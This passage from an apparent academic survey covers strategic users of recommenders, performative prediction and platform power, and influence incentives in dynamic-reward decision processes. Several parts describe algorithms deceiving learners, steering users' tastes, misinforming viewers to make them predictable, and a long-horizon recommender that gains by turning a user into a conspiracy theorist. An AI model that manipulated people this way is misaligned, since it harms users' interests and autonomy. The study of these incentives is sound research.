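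The model fits software better than people. Hartline notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already use algorithms to make repeated decisions, and some standard algorithms for this are mean-based by construction. If a person delegates bidding or shopping to a mean-based agent, the exploitation results apply directly to the agent. The agent's designer can then apply the remedy, using Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's method for converting any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. For people, the model is most plausible where feedback is occasional and conditions change slowly, as with the reputation of a label or brand.

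Computational hardness gives learners little protection. The hardness proofs rule out a method that always finds nearly the best plan, but an exploiter only needs a plan that beats the fixed strategy. Every scheme worked out above switches once, at a time that anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate in a few lines. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis limit their result to constructed games that grow with the horizon.

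Lack of information is a more serious obstacle for the exploiter, though good simulators reduce it. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that an algorithm can learn to deceive someone whose learning rule it doesn't know, provided the rule belongs to a short known list, the person's memory is limited and the algorithm has a neutral action that erases this memory. Over a long interaction, the algorithm earns at least about half of the best possible total.

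## Modelling a person who acts to steer the algorithm

A person who learns from payoffs looks back at what has worked, and an algorithm that plans ahead can exploit this. But people can also plan ahead. A strategic user chooses their behaviour partly for its effect on what the algorithm does later. For example, someone who enjoys a cat video may skip it because they expect that watching it would fill their feed with cats.

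Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff in a round when the algorithm shows a and they respond with y. A myopic user picks the response with the highest u(a, y). A strategic user picks a rule for responding that maximises the expected sum of payoffs over the remaining rounds, given what they believe about the algorithm's policy. A strategic user's behaviour therefore usually depends on how they think the algorithm works and how many rounds are left, neither of which affects a myopic user.

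### A platform with the wrong list of types

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model the platform and the user as players in a repeated game. The platform commits to an algorithm and to a list of user types it considers possible. The user knows both and then chooses how to respond to each item. In each round, the platform recommends an item, observes the response and updates its belief about the user's type by Bayes' rule.

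The platform's list of types may not include the way this user actually behaves, in which case its learning is misspecified. Its belief then tends to settle on the types that best fit the observed behaviour, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the user's responses under their actual behaviour and the probability under the type. A strategic user can work out which type the platform would settle on for each way of responding, and respond in the way that leads to the best recommendations.

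The paper's example is a film platform whose list has three types of user: people who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. One user likes 80% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies. If they click on everything they like, their first comedy click rules out the horror-only type, and the platform classifies them as someone who clicks on anything. It then shows equal amounts of horror and comedy, and the user likes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of what they see. If they never click on a comedy, the platform shows 99% horror, and they click on about 79% of its recommendations.

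Both sides gain because the user's restraint makes up for a gap in the platform's list. Cen and colleagues prove that, under a fixed algorithm, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff if both sides have the same payoffs. This also holds if their payoffs differ only in that the platform also earns from clicks that are bad for the user.

A strategic user's past clicks can mislead a platform that wants to change its algorithm. Suppose the platform has five horror films and five comedies, and considers a filter that would remove the four horror films this user likes and the four comedies they dislike. The user has never clicked on either of the two remaining films, so the platform would predict no clicks from its data. But the user likes the remaining comedy and ignored it only to keep other comedies out of the feed. If the platform starts learning from scratch with the filter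 in place, the user clicks on that comedy, the platform shows it almost exclusively, and nearly every recommendation gets a click.

This is an extreme case of a general result. Predictions from a strategic user's data can be badly wrong even if the platform's list of types can represent almost any behaviour and the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one, because a small change in the algorithm can make the user respond very differently. Adding a type to the list can also reduce what the platform earns. If the user benefits from being misread and the new type corrects the misreading, the user may switch to behaviour that earns the platform less. With myopic users, a detailed enough list gives accurate predictions for any new algorithm that responds smoothly to its beliefs.

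Cen and colleagues conclude that platforms should make steering unnecessary. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if the user gains nothing by steering and a myopic user gets a long-run payoff of at least κ. The minimum payoff excludes algorithms that show everyone films they hate, since users would gain nothing by steering those either. Cen and colleagues suggest letting users switch between several algorithms and giving them direct ways to say what they want.

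### An experiment with a music player

In the film example, the user knows exactly how the algorithm works, which no real user does. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether ordinary people change their behaviour when they learn how an algorithm will use it. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences between the groups had to come from the instructions they were given.

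Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half read that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, some participants in each half read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read nothing about how it learned.

| Comparison | Average difference (standard error) |
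|---|---|
| Read about likes, against read nothing | 2.9 more likes and dislikes (0.7) |
| Read about listening time, against read nothing | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes (0.7) |
| Expected recommendations, against did not | 3.6 more likes and dislikes (0.7) |
| Expected recommendations, against did not | 3.0 more skips within five seconds (1.0) |

People who read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who read about listening time rated 6.4. Some of this difference could be because people press a button more when the instructions mention it. That doesn't explain why people who read about listening time used likes less, or why people who expected recommendations skipped more.

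One result fits the theory poorly. A strategic user should care how the algorithm learns only if they will receive its recommendations, so the instructions should have had a larger effect on participants who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. Participants may have carried over habits from services like Spotify, or they may simply have followed the instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but somewhat weaker evidence that they plan ahead.

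In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in daily life. One had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the share varied between them with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The experiment couldn't show whether steering gets people better music, because the songs were random.

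### Standing out from the majority

People may also steer the algorithm to avoid being mistaken for someone else. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this as a signalling game, in which one player's choices reveal something about them to another. The recommender first shows new users a mix of content and counts what they consume, then picks one kind of content to show each user from then on. It has the same payoff as the user, but it assumes that early consumption reflects what the user likes.

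In one version of the example, minority users like 90% of niche items, 90% of mainstream items and nothing made for the majority. The early phase is so short that it offers, on average, only a third of an item of each kind. An item the user likes is worth 1, and the later phase counts twice as much as a single item. The recommender shows niche content to anyone who consumed a niche item or nothing, and majority content to everyone else.

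Minority users who consume whatever they like have a 26% chance of consuming something mainstream and a 74% chance of consuming nothing niche. The recommender misclassifies them as majority users when both happen, which is 0.26 × 0.74 = 19% of the time. They get 0.6 in the early phase and 0.81 × 1.8 = 1.45 later, or 2.05 in total. If they ignore mainstream items, they get only 0.3 early on, but the recommender never misclassifies them, so they get 1.8 later and 2.10 in total. The advantage of ignoring mainstream items is small here, but it grows with the weight of the later phase.

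In Haupt and colleagues' model, minority users also consume niche items they dislike. Under the rule above, this gains them nothing once they ignore mainstream items, but it helps them if the recommender treats inactivity as a sign that a user belongs to the majority. A modeller therefore has to know how the recommender treats inactivity before predicting which way people will distort their choices.

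The distortions also harm other members of the group, because they make the minority look more extreme than it is. With two types of user, each member would do at least as well if the others responded honestly. One remedy is to announce that mainstream items won't affect recommendations. Minority users can then enjoy those items freely, but the recommender loses the information those items provided. The recommender could also assume that the minority is larger than the data suggest, or change the early mix of content.

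### Skipping a tempting video

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who steer against their own impulses. The user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive side determines for how long. The deliberate side moves first by committing to a probability of engaging with each kind of item. The algorithm then responds by maximising engagement time, which is a poor measure of what the user gains.

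For example, suppose a tempting video is worth 6 to the user and keeps them watching for 20 minutes, while a useful one is worth 10 and keeps them watching for 10 minutes. Most other users prefer tempting videos and never skip them, so the algorithm starts with those. After one skip, the algorithm infers that this user is different and shows useful videos from then on.

Over N rounds, a user who watches everything gets 6N, and a user who skips the first video gets 10(N − 1). These are equal at N = 2.5, so skipping pays if there are at least three rounds. In general, if the tempting video is worth r and the useful one R, the break-even number of rounds is

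N = R / (R − r)

Shirali derives the same threshold for a user with discount factor γ, except that 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of N. In the example, γ has to exceed 0.6. If the algorithm needs several skips before it changes course, the break-even number is multiplied by the number of skips:

| Value of the tempting video | Break-even rounds, one skip needed | Break-even rounds, five skips needed |
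|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 50 |

A user needs the most foresight to steer the algorithm when the tempting video is nearly as good as the useful one. A user without enough foresight never skips the tempting video. If that video is worth 6 and the useful one is worth 10, they lose 4 in every round for as long as they stay.

The threshold matters only when other users' tastes lead the algorithm to start with tempting videos regardless of what this user has committed to. If enough people share the user's preferences and are willing to skip, the algorithm shows them useful videos from the start.

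Suppose the user can press a "not interested" button, which reveals their type without a skip but lowers their utility by 1. They still can't watch every tempting video, because an algorithm that maximises time would keep showing videos that hold them for 20 minutes instead of 10. But they can watch just under half of them. The first round then yields about 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 instead of 0, and the break-even point falls from 2.5 rounds to 2. If the tempting video is worth 9, the break-even point falls from 10 rounds to 6.5. It would fall further if pressing the button lowered utility by less.

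These results hold only if the user keeps to the plan. If a user resolves to skip tempting videos but gives in more than half the time, the algorithm gets a higher payoff from showing tempting videos than from showing others, so it would not gain by stopping.

### Steering together

One person's behaviour also affects what other people see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some do this in organised campaigns, for instance to promote marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

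In one model, the recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of everyone's ratings. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, a measure of how much of the table it accounts for. Suppose 100 people rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and 16 people do the reverse. The two patterns have strengths of √100 = 10 and √16 = 4. A recommender that discards patterns weaker than 5 therefore recommends the popular book to all 116 people.

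Suppose 20 majority readers also rate the niche book. If they rate it 0.5, the weaker pattern's strength rises only to 4.4 and the recommendations don't change. If they rate it 0.9, the strength rises to 5.3 and the 16 readers get the book they want. If they rate it above 1, the recommender also recommends the niche book to the campaigners.

At a rating of 0.9, nobody's recommendations get worse. Total ratings rise from 116 to 134, so the campaign also benefits a platform that profits from engagement, even though the campaigners may see it as a protest. However, the model doesn't count the time the campaigners spend on a book they don't care about.

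Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign on data from the book site Goodreads, with a small language model as the recommender. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than most real campaigns could recruit.

### Delaying the effect of a response

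A designer can also try to make steering unprofitable. Li and Lin's *Learning to Design Information* (2025) studies a designer who sends signals to influence a person, as the prosecutor did with the judge, but doesn't know the person's initial beliefs. One of its examples is a language-model platform that charges by the token and advises customers whether to proceed with a request.

The designer can learn a person's beliefs by binary search. It chooses a signal that would persuade only people whose initial confidence is above some level, then observes whether this person acts on it, which halves the range of possible beliefs. A strategic person might act against their immediate interest to mislead this search.

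Li and Lin's defence is to record one response, then keep the signalling rule fixed for m more rounds and ignore everything the person does in them. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the person discounts the future by γ per round, a distorted response can gain them at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ):

| Delay m | Largest gain, γ = 0.9 | Largest gain, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 81 |
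| 40 | 0.13 | 66 |
| 660 | practically 0 | 0.13 |

With a delay of 40, a person with γ = 0.9 won't give up more than 0.13 now to mislead the designer. They may still distort a response when they are nearly indifferent, but this causes only a small error in the estimate. More patient people require much longer delays, and against someone who doesn't discount the future, no learning algorithm can bring the designer's average loss to zero.

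The delay can hurt an honest user. Suppose the viewer who prefers useful videos worth 10 to tempting ones worth 6 can truthfully say so without losing anything. With a delay of 20 rounds, they sit through 20 more tempting videos and lose 20 × 4 = 80. If the algorithm needs ten such answers in succession before changing anything, the ten delays add up to 200 rounds and the loss is 800.

The delay can also stop people from communicating at all. If the viewer's only way to show what they want is to skip a video worth 6, and γ = 0.9, the future gain from skipping is 36 without a delay and 4.4 with a delay of 20. They stop skipping, and the algorithm never finds out what they prefer. The defence blocks costly truthful signals along with costly lies. (In the token example, slow learning may actually help an honest customer, because the platform profits whenever they proceed and can persuade them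 better once it knows their beliefs.)

### Choosing between a myopic, a learning and a strategic person

A myopic model is a reasonable starting point when a single response has little visible effect on later recommendations, or when the person is unlikely to return. A learning model suits people who can see what they gained from each action but don't know how the algorithm works. A strategic model is worth the extra complexity when people have some idea how the algorithm uses their responses and expect to stay beyond the break-even point.

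The three models make different predictions about how people respond to the same items after a change:

| Change | Myopic | Learning | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform announces a new use of people's responses | No effect | No effect until payoffs change | Immediate effect |
| The platform changes the algorithm without announcing it | No effect | Gradual effect as payoffs change | No effect until people notice |
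| The platform announces that personalisation will end soon | No effect | No effect until payoffs change | Steering stops |

If a modeller treats strategic people as myopic, their estimated tastes will appear to jump when the platform changes its algorithm or describes it differently. This can happen even when the model fits all the earlier data well, as it did for the film service. The opposite mistake is to treat myopic people as strategic, and so to interpret a skipped video as an attempt to steer the algorithm when the person was just bored. Such a model wrongly predicts that people will watch these videos once their responses no longer affect what the algorithm shows them.

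A private mode removes embarrassment as well as the incentive to steer, so a change in behaviour there isn't clear evidence of steering. When Haupt and colleagues asked 100 TikTok users what they would do in such a mode, 10 said they would watch things they now avoid being associated with, and 9 mentioned content they didn't want filling their feed. Only the second answer is evidence of steering. The music experiment avoids this problem by changing what people read about how the algorithm learns.

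Strategic people may also be wrong about the algorithm. Listeners using the music player changed their behaviour even though nothing they did affected the songs. A modeller who assumes people know the true policy could mistake such behaviour for random error, so it is worth asking people how they think the algorithm works before fitting a strategic model.

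## Modelling a population instead of one person

Many platforms deploy one system to all their users, collect the resulting behaviour in bulk and fit the next system to it. To study this cycle, a modeller can leave out individual people's states and describe only how the distribution of behaviour depends on the deployed system. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard framework. A prediction is performative if it changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. For example, if a recommender predicts that a video will be popular and displays it prominently, more people watch it.

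Let θ stand for the settings of the deployed system, such as the weights of a neural network. The distribution map D takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of behaviour that results from deploying θ. D replaces both the update rule and the observation rule. One way to build D is to take a model of individuals, hold θ fixed until their states settle, and record the distribution of their behaviour y.

This construction also shows that the shortcut is safe only if people's behaviour settles before the next deployment, and settles in the same place whatever came before. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the basic framework, people respond to each system as if it were the first one ever deployed. In the boredom example, a cut in quality took several rounds to have its full effect, so a map of the long-run effect suits a platform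 that keeps each quality level for many rounds, but not one that changes it every round. No such map fits Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation, because people using the same AI end up with full skill or none, depending on where they start.

### Stable and optimal points

The performative risk of a system is its average loss on the behaviour that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(y; θ)], where y follows D(θ)

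An optimal point is a system with the lowest performative risk. A system is a stable point if no other system has a lower average loss on the behaviour the first one produces. Retraining it on that behaviour therefore changes nothing.

The two can differ. In a small example, a platform chooses how much exposure q to give a type of content. Exposure costs q²/2 and earns q times users' average interest, which is 1 + 0.25q because people come to like what they see. Profit is the negative of the loss. If the platform observes average interest m and treats it as fixed, its profit qm − q²/2 is highest at q = m. It starts with no exposure, observes interest of 1, and retrains repeatedly.

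| Deployment | Exposure | Interest it produces | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Second | 1.25 | 1.3125 | 0.86 |
| Third | 1.3125 | 1.328 | 0.88 |
| Stable point | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Optimal point | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Retraining settles at an exposure of 1.33, where exposure equals the interest it produces. A platform that accounts for the effect of exposure q on interest instead maximises q(1 + 0.25q) − q²/2 and chooses q = 2.

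Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The condition involves three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population, the most that the distribution of behaviour moves when θ moves by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average amount by which people's behaviour would have to shift to turn one into the other.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how clearly the data favour one system.
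- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as behaviour or θ changes.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.25 and β and γ are both 1, so the distance falls to a quarter of its previous value each time.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose exposure costs a flat 1 per unit and can't exceed 2, and interest is 1.01 − 0.01q. With no exposure, interest is 1.01, just above the cost, so the platform picks 2. Interest then drops to 0.99, so it picks 0, and the cycle repeats forever. People barely respond to exposure, but with a flat cost the loss has no curvature (γ = 0), so a tiny change in interest swings the platform from one extreme to the other.

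Even when retraining converges, it may settle far from the optimum. With the original cost of q²/2, the gap depends on how strongly interest responds:

| Average interest | Stable exposure (profit) | Optimal exposure (profit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 0.25q | 0.8 (0.32) | 0.67 (0.33) |
| 1 | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) |
| 1 + 0.25q | 1.33 (0.89) | 2 (1) |
| 1 + 0.4q | 1.67 (1.39) | 5 (2.5) |
| 1 + 0.6q | 2.5 (3.13) | As much as possible (no limit) |

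In the last row, retraining settles at a moderate level although more exposure would always pay.

### Learning what people want and steering it

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) splits the effect of a new system into two parts. Learning is the improvement on people's existing behaviour, and steering is the further improvement that comes from changing that behaviour. If the platform raises exposure from 1.33 to 2 while interest stays at 1.33, profit falls by 0.22, from 0.89 to 0.67. Steering then raises interest to 1.5, which adds 0.33 to profit and accounts for all of the platform's overall gain of 0.11.

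A platform at the stable point can't see this in its current data, from which it would wrongly predict a profit of 0.67 at an exposure of 2. A platform at the optimum would also predict wrongly from its data. With interest at 1.5, it would expect to earn 1.125 by cutting exposure to 1.5, but interest falls after the cut and profit is only 0.94. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the platform observes nothing there that gives it a reason to change its choice.

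Checking stability takes data from one deployment, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other system would perform once people had responded to it. In the example, the platform could work this out from its first two deployments. Interest rose by 0.0625 when exposure rose by 0.25, which gives the slope of 0.25. This calculation assumes that the response is linear and that nothing else changed. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimum generally requires exploring the whole distribution map.

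A stable point also reflects the platform's influence. Retraining raised average interest from 1 to 1.33, even though the platform never took its own effect into account. A system can therefore change people even when its objective doesn't reward changing them.

When the objective is accurate prediction, steering can mean making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same example works for a viewer. Suppose a viewer watches a film with probability 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.5), where p is the platform's published prediction. The stable prediction is 0.77, which is also the true probability once the viewer has seen it. A prediction of 0.9 raises the true probability to 0.8, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.170 against 0.179. The viewer's choice becomes easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds. A platform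 that minimises performative risk therefore misinforms the viewer about how likely they are to watch.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can match outcomes exactly on average, even within every subgroup, and still have the highest possible performative risk. The simplest case is a viewer who watches with exactly the probability the platform predicts. Every prediction is then correct on average and stable, but a prediction of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a prediction of 1 is always right. An auditor who checked only whether predictions matched outcomes on average would approve both, and would find no sign in the data that the platform had any influence.

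### Performative power

How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as

P = max over θ of the average over people i of E[dist(yᵢ, yᵢ(θ))]

Here yᵢ is person i's present behaviour, yᵢ(θ) is what they would do under an alternative system θ, and dist is a chosen measure of the distance between them, such as the difference in hours watched. The maximum covers every system the firm could deploy instead. Opposite changes don't cancel, so if a new ranking leads half of users to watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, the firm's power is at least one hour even though average watch time is unchanged.

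In the exposure example, suppose the platform is at the stable point, can choose any exposure from 0 to 2, and affects everyone equally. It can change interest most by ending exposure, which lowers interest from 1.33 to 1, so its power over interest is 0.33. Hardt and colleagues prove that the gain from steering is at most 4LP, where P is the platform's power and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of behaviour. The bound is loose here, allowing a gain of 2.67 when the actual gain is 0.11. It is more useful when power is near zero, because it then implies that steering can do little better than ordinary learning.

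Competition reduces power. Hardt and colleagues show that in an idealised market with many equal firms, each firm's choice approaches the stable point, while firms that collude choose the optimal one. If interest in the exposure example depends on the average exposure across all platforms, a monopolist chooses 2, two competing platforms choose 1.6 each, and ten choose 1.38 each. A platform with many rivals has less reason to increase people's interest, because its rivals share the benefit.

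In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured power directly by building a browser extension that rearranged search results at random. Over five months, 85 participants used it for their everyday searches, producing about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. On the few searches with shopping boxes, a lower rank combined with boxes and advertisements cut the top result's clicks by about two thirds.

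Power is the maximum effect across all alternatives, so the effect of any one alternative is a lower bound on it. Google's power over clicks on the top result was therefore at least 0.27 for these participants. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so they may not be typical, but the European Commission had reported that a two-place drop had a similar effect in Britain.

An analyst can sometimes get a bound without running an experiment. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study that compared search advertisements scoring just above and just below the cut-off for the top slot. Advertisements in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per display than those in the second slot, an increase of 21%.

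The search experiment also shows what near-stability looks like in practice. Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that ranked by raw clicks would tend to confirm whatever order it had started with. (Google's own order did contain real information, since its top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did there.)

But these are immediate effects on behaviour. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that an altered page doesn't affect the same person's later searches, and they kept the changes small partly for this reason. A permanent change could have a smaller effect if users learned to scroll further or switched to another search engine, or a larger one if they came to prefer the sites they saw. In terms of the individual models, the experiment measures the observation rule but not the update rule.

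### When past systems still matter

Stateful versions of the framework let the distribution of behaviour depend on earlier deployments as well. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a 2022 version by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj, in which behaviour moves a fraction α of the way towards its long-run distribution each round:

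D(t) = (1 − α)D(t − 1) + αD(θ(t))

With α = 0.2, retraining in the exposure example still settles at 1.33, but each round removes only 15% of the remaining distance instead of 75%. The delay matters more for experiments. If the platform raises exposure from 1.33 to 2, interest reaches only 1.37 in the first round and profit drops from 0.89 to 0.73, so a platform that tested for only one round would reject the better policy. Profit passes its old level in the fifth round, and the platform recovers its early losses by the eleventh.

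In 2026, Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic proposed another version, which mixes the response to the current system with a distribution that the system can't affect. This suits a population that also reacts to news or the seasons.

### Stability without assumptions about people

Until recently, proofs that a system would become stable assumed that people respond weakly and smoothly. But real responses can jump. For example, if schools give extra support to pupils whose predicted success is below a cut-off, graduation rates will change abruptly at that cut-off.

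If a population's response to predictions is discontinuous, there may be no stable point. Suppose an app forecasts how full a café will be, from 0 to 1, and everyone stays away if the forecast is above 0.5 but comes otherwise. No forecast can come true, and if the app retrains only on the latest day, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that some public forecast must come true if the outcome responds to it continuously.

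Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by asking for a stable mixture of systems instead of a single stable system. They prove that if an algorithm has total regret R after T rounds, picking at random among the systems it deployed is stable to within R/T on average. This holds however people respond, provided the losses are bounded. Regret here is how much more loss the deployed systems incurred than the best fixed system would have on the same data.

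In the café example, an app that fits its forecast to all past days starts with 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, and approaches 0.5. This method is called follow the leader, and it has low regret here because squared error is a sharply curved loss. The café is full on half the days and empty on the others, so the forecast is off by about 0.5 every day, but no constant forecast would have done better on those days.

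The result covers common training methods, including gradient descent with convex losses, and extends to stateful populations and to several platforms that share users. It also avoids the need to find a single stable system, which is computationally hard in general when people respond strongly.

Stability, which Farina and Perdomo present as protection against runaway feedback loops, provides that protection only in the sense that the operator has no reason, on the data it has seen, to prefer another fixed system. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the latest system is stable, that people stop changing, or that the performative risk is low. In the exposure example, the same method settles at 1.33 and earns 0.89, and Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can be the worst possible ones.

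Recommendations can be stable and still shift a reader's opinion, as Rossi and colleagues' news recommender shows. If it always shows a neutral reader articles in favour of an issue, the reader ends up three times as likely to click on those as on articles against it. No fixed choice of side would have earned more clicks in hindsight, so this sequence of recommendations is stable. Always showing articles against the issue would have been just as stable, but would have moved the reader to the other side.

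### What the population view loses

The distribution of behaviour doesn't identify who changed. Suppose half of a platform's users start with interest 0.5 and half with 1.5, and the platform raises exposure from 0 to 2. Average interest rises from 1 to 1.5 in each of these cases:

| What happened | Interest afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone became more interested by 0.5 | Half at 1, half at 2 |
| The less interested users rose to 1.5 | Everyone at 1.5 |
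| The less interested users left | Everyone at 1.5 |

The full distribution distinguishes the first case from the other two, but not those two from each other. Half the users changed their tastes in one, while in the other nobody's taste changed and the platform lost half its audience. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses an earlier classification by Nicolò Pagan and colleagues that treats these as different feedback loops, one acting on individuals and the other on who is in the data. To tell them apart, the analyst has to track the same people over time, including those who leave.

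Recording more about users only partly helps to distinguish a change in who uses a platform from a change in how people behave. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish a change in users' characteristics from a change in how those characteristics relate to behaviour. If older users leave and people of each age behave as before, data on age will show that the mix of users has changed. But if the users who leave differ in some way the platform doesn't record, the remaining users of each age will seem to have changed their behaviour.

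A distribution map also doesn't show why behaviour changed. The same rise in clicks could come from new beliefs, a new habit or an attempt to steer the algorithm. A fitted map can still predict behaviour under systems similar to those the platform has tried. It is of little use for predicting what would happen if the platform explained its algorithm to users or let them turn personalisation off, because their response would depend on why they clicked.

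Finally, the framework provides no basis for judging users' welfare. An "optimal" system has the lowest loss for its operator, and users' interests count only if the operator includes them in that loss. Hardt and colleagues likewise distinguish power from harm, and say that inferring harm from power takes further argument. A user whose interest rose from 0.5 to 1.5 may have discovered a lasting pleasure or formed a habit they regret, and D(θ) would be the same in both cases.

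## Setting the algorithm's objective and planning horizon

In the exposure example, retraining raised users' interest even though the platform ignored its own effect on them. An algorithm that plans several rounds ahead can account for that effect. What its objective rewards and how many rounds it counts determine whether it gains by changing the person.

### A reward function that can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, which the algorithm's actions can't alter. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace this model with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A DR-MDP has a situation s outside the person, the person's state x, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probabilities of the next s and x. It also has a separate reward function R_x for each personal state x, so the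 same event can be worth 10 to a person in one state and −100 to the same person in another.

In practice, R_x is whatever a preference-learning method would infer from the person at that moment, so it reflects their moods, beliefs and mistakes as well as their tastes.

The modeller has to decide which R_x judges each round. The most common choice is real-time reward, which judges every round by the person's state in that round:

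Σ R_x(t)(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

A recommender that maximises total clicks over many rounds does roughly this, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. Some modellers instead treat x as part of the situation and write a single reward function that depends on it. This seems to avoid the decision, but in its usual reading it is real-time reward under another name. (Other choices, such as judging everything by the person's initial tastes, amount to different welfare standards.)

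### Influence and the inaction baseline

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the algorithm always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the states they pass through:

P(x(0), …, x(H−1) | policy) ≠ P(x(0), …, x(H−1) | inaction)

Here H is the horizon. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every optimal policy under that objective changes the person's course.

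This definition includes side effects. For example, an objective that rewards only randomness in the algorithm's choices has an influence incentive if random choices change people's tastes. Earlier definitions based on causal diagrams count influence only when it is a means to more reward. They are more useful for explaining why an algorithm influences users, but less useful than the broader definition for predicting what will happen to those users.

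The baseline is harder to define, because a feed, unlike a chatbot, always has to show something. In Rossi and colleagues' model, again with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a news reader whose opinion starts at 0.5 stays there if the recommender always matches that opinion. If the recommender instead picks a side by coin toss, the reader's average opinion falls to 0.25. Matching therefore has no influence relative to the initial opinion, but it leaves the opinion twice as strong as random content would. A claim that a recommender does or doesn't influence people means little unless the modeller states the baseline.

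### The conspiracy example

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an algorithm can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His judgement of each action depends on his state:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

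Bob starts in his natural state, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100. Over H rounds, constant exposure yields a total real-time reward of 100H − 200, and doing nothing yields 10H.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is longer than two rounds, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Ten rounds of this policy are worth −1,000 when judged by his initial preferences. With a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, the policy is best when γ is above 0.55, which is low by the field's standards.

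Adding up ratings from different times assumes that they share a scale, and the data don't guarantee this. One could object that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first judgement should be much lower than −100 and should fall further as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own ratings in the same way, and each would keep making his ratings more extreme to outweigh the other's.

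Another of their examples shows how much depends on that assumption. A person initially values inaction at 5 and an intervention at 0. After one intervention, he values inaction at 25 and a further intervention at 20. In both states he would rather the algorithm did nothing. Over ten rounds, however, intervening every time except the last yields 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, while inaction yields 50. The algorithm gains only because it turns him into someone who gives higher ratings. Anyone who trains on ratings or reactions should check for this, since higher ratings don't necessarily mean that people are better served.

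### Why a long horizon favours changing the person

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for processes with a finite number of situations and no chance events, in which the person has two possible states and can't return to the initial one after leaving it. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy could earn without it, maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

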